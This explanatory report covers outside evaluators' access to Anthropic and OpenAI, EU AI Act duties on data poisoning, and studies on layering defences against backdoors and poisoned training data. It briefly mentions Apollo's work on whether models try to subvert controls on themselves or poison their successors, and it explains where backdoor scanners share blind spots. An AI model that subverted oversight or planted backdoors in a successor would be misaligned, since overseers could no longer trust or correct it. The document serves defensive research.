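Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a six-person METR team was getting employee-like access to the company. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require the team to remove certain narrow categories of information, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

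The redactions can still be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An outside check for poisoned training data could face the same problem, because Anthropic says training information may be too commercially sensitive to publish.

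OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors, each with a limited task:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
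- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. The two organisations also plan a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

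NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme falls short of the promise. One limit he quotes is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

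The four OpenAI assessments examine what a model might do of its own accord, and none has the stated aim of finding poison or backdoors planted by an outsider. Apollo comes closest to addressing tampering, because it is interested in whether a model would interfere with its successors and gives poisoning a successor as an example of what a misaligned model might attempt. METR's role at Anthropic is broader and could cover tampering, although its November assessment was about research speed.

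OpenAI says that assessors receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. With these, an evaluator could look for tampering by replaying part of a training run or searching the data for poison, which an outsider with only the finished model can't do. The companies would have to add such a search to an assessor's task.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this advice a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must also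 limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation.

These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The EU postponed both dates in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists the delay in writing technical standards as one reason.

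The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after it goes on sale. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on poisoning and adversarial examples. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first group of high-risk systems has to comply with Article 15. Neither article sets how often a provider must repeat an attack test.

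Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't mention poisoning by name. Under *Recital 114*, which explains the purpose of these rules, developers should test their models, especially before first release, and continuously assess and reduce systemic risks. The testing can be internal or independent.

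*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies legal difficulties in both Article 15 and Article 55. One practical difficulty is that Article 15 sets no minimum robustness or maximum attack success rate. The Commission must instead encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers preparing for December 2027 therefore have no harmonised standard yet for testing a model against poisoning or adversarial examples.

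## Combining defences without one undoing another

Every defence has gaps, so the usual advice is to use several. Reese and colleagues recommend "defence in depth", which combines careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filters, ordinary cybersecurity and monitoring. There is much less research on how well such layers work together. Abad and colleagues found that less than 1% of backdoor defences cover every stage, and most experiments on combinations have tested only two defences at a time.

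### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a company runs three checks on every model it downloads. Each check misses 20% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the results depend on how many have to raise an alarm before the company rejects a model:

| Rule for rejecting a model | Backdoored models missed | Clean models rejected |
|---|---|---|
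| One check, used alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any of the three raises an alarm | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two raise an alarm | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three raise an alarm | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones, and their errors are independent. Flagging a model when any check raises an alarm misses only 0.8% of backdoored models (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but it also flags 14.3% of clean ones (1 − 0.95³). Requiring two alarms gives fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single check, which may suit a company that can't investigate one clean model in seven.

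The low miss rates are correct only if the checks miss backdoors independently of one another. Suppose instead that 10% of backdoors are of a kind that passes all three checks. If each check still misses 20% overall, it misses about 11% of the other backdoors. Even if the company acts on any single alarm, the three checks together miss 10.1% of backdoors, over 12 times the 0.8% in the table. This figure applies only if attackers choose their backdoors without knowing about the checks. An attacker who has found the kind that passes all three will use it every time, so the checks will miss all of that attacker's backdoors.

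The calculation also assumes that each check works as well alongside the others as it does alone. This is reasonable for scanners, which examine a model without changing it. But many defences change the training data or weights that the next defence works on. Researchers call it interference when adding one defence improves or worsens the performance of another.

### Detectors from different teams

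TrojAI provides some evidence on whether scanners share blind spots. Reese and colleagues report two studies that combined the scores detectors had already given each model. They justify this with Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that jurors are each right more often than not and err independently.

The scores of TrojAI's best detectors were not independent, with an average correlation of between 0.68 and 0.87 in each round. Some pairs were almost identical, probably because teams submitted several versions of the same detector. These correlations don't show how often the detectors made the same mistakes, because good detectors should also agree when they are right.

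The first study covered nine rounds and used two statistical methods to weight each detector's score. It measured the results by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers. Lower is better, and a detector that always gave a 50% probability of a backdoor would score 0.69. A combination beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the models used to set the weights, but in only five rounds on held-out models.

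Some of the failures were severe. In a round with question-answering models, one combination scored 0.70 on the held-out models (lower is better), slightly worse than answering "50%" every time, while the best single detector scored 0.40. Reese and colleagues think the combinations had overfitted to the models used to set their weights. They conclude that the best individual detectors are currently more reliable than either combination method.

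The second study had better results with random forests, which average the answers of many small decision trees. It covered only two of the nine rounds. These are the losses on held-out models, with the best single detector from the first study for comparison:

| Detectors used | Image classifiers | Sentiment classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors, from every team | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection from every team | 0.149 | 0.218 |
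| The best team's detectors only | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| The best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |

For the image classifiers, five detectors from three teams did as well as all 17. Combining detectors from one team helped much less, presumably because they shared more mistakes. A company adding a second scanner should therefore choose one from a different team, ideally based on a different method. The company may not be able to copy the random forests, which the testers trained on detector scores for 288 labelled image classifiers and 480 labelled sentiment classifiers.

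### Predicting which defences will conflict

Defences that change the data or the model can also undo each other. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) describes two ways this can happen.

A later defence can undo an earlier one by removing a weakness that the earlier one relies on. For example, some developers watermark a model by planting a harmless backdoor in it. If they suspect that someone has copied the model, they can present the secret trigger to the suspect model and see whether it responds. A defence that removes backdoors can also remove this watermark. A later defence can also overwrite the changes made by the earlier one.

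Duddu and colleagues turned these ideas into a method called Def\Con, which predicts conflicts without training anything. The user answers up to four questions:

1. Do both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training)?
2. If so, does the second one change the whole dataset or the whole model? If it does, Def\Con predicts a conflict, because the second defence will override the first. Otherwise it predicts none.
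3. If they act at different stages, does the first one rely on a weakness such as a backdoor? If not, Def\Con predicts no conflict.
4. If it does, does the second defence protect against that weakness? If so, Def\Con predicts a conflict.

The method correctly predicted the outcome for four of the five combinations that worked in earlier research and all three that didn't, an average accuracy of 90% across the two groups. On 30 combinations that Duddu and colleagues tested themselves, using small classifiers for pictures of clothes and faces, the average was 86%. The simpler rule of putting each defence at a different stage scored 40% on the earlier results and 36% on the new ones.

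One of Def\Con's wrong predictions was that adversarial training wouldn't conflict with removing backdoors afterwards, a combination a company might well want to use. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) points out that Duddu and colleagues found a conflict in their own experiments. Def\Con seems to have missed it because adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness, so the method stops at its third question. It asks about overwriting only when both defences act at the same stage, yet pruning a finished network can also remove what it learned from adversarial training.

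The experiments are also an imperfect standard for judging the predictions. In the face classifier, fine-tuning alone left an average attack success rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points over five runs. When a defence's results vary this much, it is hard to tell whether a second defence has weakened it. Duddu and colleagues also left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, and Def\Con doesn't predict how a combination will affect clean accuracy.

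### Landseer's 700 combinations

Landseer is software that tests combinations of defences by running them. Sharma and colleagues began with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, four were designed for tables of data rather than images, and six had bugs that the team couldn't fix. That left 14 whose results the team could reproduce, and it used 11 of these.

Only five of the 11 defences protect against altered inputs or poisoned data. The others watermark a model, detect copies of it, protect the privacy of its training data or explain its answers. Landseer combined the 11 in over 700 ways, always using the CIFAR-10 photographs and a small image classifier called ResNet-20.

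To find interference, Landseer compares each combination of defences with the same combination minus one defence. It disregards changes of less than 2% in any measure, and labels changes of 2% to 5% moderate and larger ones severe, whether they are improvements or losses. For example, if adding a data filter raised a network's accuracy under attack from 45% to 52%, Landseer would record severe interference.

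How well defences combined depended heavily on the stage at which each acted. Removing outliers from the training data before adversarial training improved the scores of both defences by more than 5%. Removing backdoors after adversarial training conflicted with it, as Duddu and colleagues had found. Combining adversarial training with a defence that cleans inputs after training worked better than using either alone.

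Both successful pairings warrant caution. Duddu and colleagues excluded data filtering and input cleaning from their experiments because earlier research had found that such defences weren't robust. Sharma and colleagues don't explain why the outlier filter's own score improved, which is puzzling because filtering finishes before adversarial training starts. They also set the filter's expected share of outliers to 10% of the data, so their result is weak evidence about attacks that use a few hundred examples in a very large dataset.

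The order of defences also mattered, but sometimes only when a third defence was present. Sharma and colleagues filtered the data either before or after adding a watermark. The order made no difference with these two steps alone, but when they added adversarial training or backdoor removal, filtering first gave better results, and the watermark was more than 5% easier to detect. Testing only pairs of defences would have missed this effect. It may occur because a filter applied second removes some of the watermarked images, leaving enough for the watermark to survive ordinary training but not a further defence that weakens it.

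Defences applied before or during training affected others in over 95% of combinations, a figure that includes improvements. Sharma and colleagues suggest that defences applied later may be easier to combine.

Some of the interference may be noise. When the team checked whether they could reproduce a published defence, they allowed a difference of 3%, which they describe as typical variation between runs and which is more than the 2% that counts as interference. In one pipeline of five defences, adding either a tool that detects copied models or one that explains the model's answers raised accuracy under attack by more than 5%. Neither tool is supposed to change the model, so it is hard to see how either could have made it more robust. Landseer can repeat each combination with different random seeds, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many repeats they ran.

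The experiments used a target ε of 50, which limits what the results show about differential privacy. At that ε, one training example can multiply an outcome's probability by up to about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee puts no useful bound on poisoning. A smaller ε needs more noise, which might interfere much more with other defences.

Landseer also compared its results for 15 pairs of defences with earlier research. It found conflicts in eight pairs and none in the other seven. Thirteen of these results agreed with at least one earlier study, but three contradicted at least one. For example, Duddu and colleagues found no conflict between adversarial training and a tool for explaining answers, while Landseer did. The two teams used different explanation tools, images and networks, any of which could account for the difference. A company therefore can't assume that two defences that worked together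 in a paper will also work together in its own system.

### Does adversarial training help or hurt against backdoors?

Adversarial training may affect backdoors even when the defender is not trying to remove them. In 2020, Weng and colleagues reported a trade-off between robustness to adversarial inputs and robustness to backdoors. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises this and several later studies as finding that networks made robust to certain altered inputs can become more vulnerable to backdoors. This is plausible because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns and rely on bold ones, and a backdoor trigger such as a bright patch in the corner of a photograph is a bold pattern that reliably predicts the attacker's label.

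Other experiments found the opposite. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training, even when only 5% of the training data was poisoned. After adversarial training, it worked at most 5% of the time, including at higher poisoning rates. With 5% of the data poisoned, the adversarially trained network got 7% of its training examples wrong, compared with 1% for the ordinary network. This is roughly what one would expect if that network had learned the clean examples but not the poisoned ones.

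The watermarking experiments also suggest that adversarial training can weaken backdoors. Landseer's watermark was a backdoor triggered by a 5-by-5-pixel patch, and adversarial training interfered with it. Duddu and colleagues review earlier work that found the same. This effect is useful for preventing backdoors, but it creates a conflict for a developer who wants to keep the watermark. The review also cites a case in which a watermark survived because it changed the images by more than the limit used in adversarial training.

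In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) offer a way to reconcile these results. They tried adversarial training with different kinds and sizes of altered input, and found that its effect on backdoors depends on the kind. Training on spatial changes, which move parts of a picture instead of recolouring them, gave notable protection against the usual patch triggers. They also propose a hybrid that worked satisfactorily against several kinds of backdoor. The early warning therefore seems right for some forms of adversarial training but not all.

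The benefit is also limited for natural trojans, the shortcuts a network learns without any attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports tests on five adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. In those trained to resist only small changes, one search method still found small patches that fooled the network more than 70% of the time. For the classifier trained against the largest changes, the patch needed to fool it was too big to count as a backdoor, but that classifier was also considerably less accurate.

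Adversarial training, used to help a network resist altered inputs, may also stop backdoors, make them worse, or do neither. A company can check by planting a few test backdoors in its own training data, training the network with and without adversarial training, and comparing the attack success rates.

### Adding defences to a language model one after another

Developers of language models often add protections over time. A company might first train a model to refuse harmful requests, then make it forget some private data, then reduce its use of stereotypes. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether each new protection preserves the earlier one.

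They used six models with 1 to 8 billion weights and six defences, two for each of three problems:

| Problem | First defence | Second defence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | DPO: trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones | CAT: adversarial training that alters the numbers representing the input text |
| Leaking memorised data | NPO: makes the unwanted answers less likely | RMU: scrambles the model's internal representation of the data |
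| Stereotypes | Unbias: makes the model unlearn stereotyped associations | Task vector: subtracts a change in the weights linked to bias |

Each defence can follow any of the four that target a different problem. This gives 24 ordered pairs per model, or 144 in total. Meng and colleagues measured how much of the first defence's benefit disappeared when they added the second:

share lost = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₀ − S₁)

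Here S₀ is the risk in the original model, S₁ the risk after the first defence, and S₂ the risk after both. In the smaller Llama model, for example, DPO cut the share of harmful answers to a set of risky prompts from about 65% to 46.7%. NPO then made the model forget the private data but raised the share of harmful answers to 51.0%, reversing 23% of the reduction from DPO.

In 57 of the 144 pairs (40%), the second defence reduced its own target risk but weakened the earlier protection. This count includes very small losses, such as one of 0.04% of the original benefit, and Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once. Even if the second defence had no real effect on the earlier protection, random variation in the scores could produce some loss in about half of the pairs. The larger losses are therefore more informative. In 31 pairs, the model lost more than a tenth of the earlier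 benefit, and in ten of those it lost more than half.

Adversarial training (CAT) showed the clearest pattern. When it followed either defence against stereotypes, the model lost between 19% and 72% of the earlier defence's benefit in all 12 cases. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a loss 12 times out of 12, so this result is convincing despite the single runs. DPO, which also targets harmful answers, had mixed effects when it followed those defences.

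Order mattered here too. The second defence weakened the first in 30 of the 48 pairs that began with a defence against stereotypes, but in only ten of the 48 that ended with one. In the smaller Llama model, adding RMU after DPO undid 31% of DPO's benefit, while adding DPO after RMU slightly increased RMU's. But an order that works in one model may fail in another. Adding NPO after DPO undid 70% of the protection against harmful answers in the smaller Gemma model, but strengthened it in the larger one.

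To explain the conflicts, Meng and colleagues examined the models' activations in 11 selected cases. For each problem, they found a direction in the activations, much as TrojAI's linear probes did for backdoors. They then measured how far each defence moved the activations along the first problem's direction. In all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened, the second defence had, on balance, moved the activations in the opposite direction to the first defence, while in the three cases without a loss it had moved them in the same direction.

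This suggested a remedy, which is to penalise the second round of training whenever it pushes back. If a is the movement caused by the first defence and b is the movement since then, the penalty depends on

max(0, −a · b)²

Suppose the first defence moved an activation by a = −2. If the second moves it by b = +0.5, then −a · b = 1 and the penalty applies. If the second instead moves it by b = −0.5, then −a · b = −1 and there is no penalty, so the second defence can still reinforce the first.

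In six conflicts, the second defence had originally removed between 5% and 70% of the earlier defence's benefit. The penalty eliminated this loss, and the second defence kept at least 97% of its own benefit. However, all six conflicts were among the 11 cases used to develop the explanation, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on other cases.

None of these defences targets backdoors, so the study can't show how often later training would undo a backdoor repair. It does show that a successful update can weaken an earlier protection with little change in scores on a general ability test, since most of the models scored nearly the same on MMLU. A developer might adapt the penalty to protect a backdoor repair, but would need examples of the first problem to measure a and b. For a backdoor, these are inputs containing the trigger, which the developer may not have.

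### Testing a combination before relying on it

The methods of these studies are simple enough for a company to copy. To test two defences, it would measure the system with neither, with each alone and with both, using attacks on every weakness that either defence is meant to cover. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance. If the defences can be applied in either order, the company should test both orders. Amulet, an open-source library for measuring how a defence against one risk affects others (Aalto University, 2026), could save some of the programming.

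Testing every combination of defences soon becomes impractical. Five defences form only ten pairs, but if they can be applied in any order, all five can be arranged in 120 ways. A company can reasonably start with the defences that change the data or weights, and test the exact sequence it plans to use. Scanners and signature checks don't change either, so they can't weaken each other in this way, although their false alarms still add up.

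### Which layer covers which gap

In the table below, "measured" means researchers have tested the two layers together. "Argued" means they have only been tested separately, but how each works suggests that the second should cover what the first misses.

| Stage and defence | Attack it covers | Blind spot | Other layer that could cover it | Evidence for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: hashes, signatures and safe file formats | Swapped files and code that runs on loading | Poison added before the publisher signed the file | Data screening, or a scan of the weights | Argued |
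| Training: transcripts, attestations or proofs | Undeclared data and secret changes to the procedure | Poison in the declared data | Data screening | Argued |
| Before training: data screening | Poisoned examples that stand out | Rare or natural-looking poison | Partition and vote | Argued |
| Training: partition and vote | Any poison within the certified radius | Triggers added to the input | Random noise on the input, with a joint certificate | Measured, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
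| Training: adversarial training | Small changes to the input | Backdoors with large triggers | Data screening before training | Measured: both scores improved in one small network (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Training: adversarial training | Small changes to the input | Backdoors with large triggers | Backdoor removal after training | Measured: the two conflicted (Sharma and colleagues) |
| Finished model: a backdoor scanner | The kinds of backdoor it was built to find | Other kinds of backdoor | A scanner from a different team | Measured: lower loss in two TrojAI rounds (Reese and colleagues) |
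| Finished model: repair | Backdoors that the repair reaches | Unknown or dormant triggers | Input filters and limited permissions | Argued |
| Use: input and output filters | Familiar attacks | Attacks adapted to the filter | Limited permissions and human approval | Argued |
| Updates: repeated attack tests | Attacks that the testers try | Attacks nobody has thought of | Monitoring, and a safe earlier version to return to | Argued |
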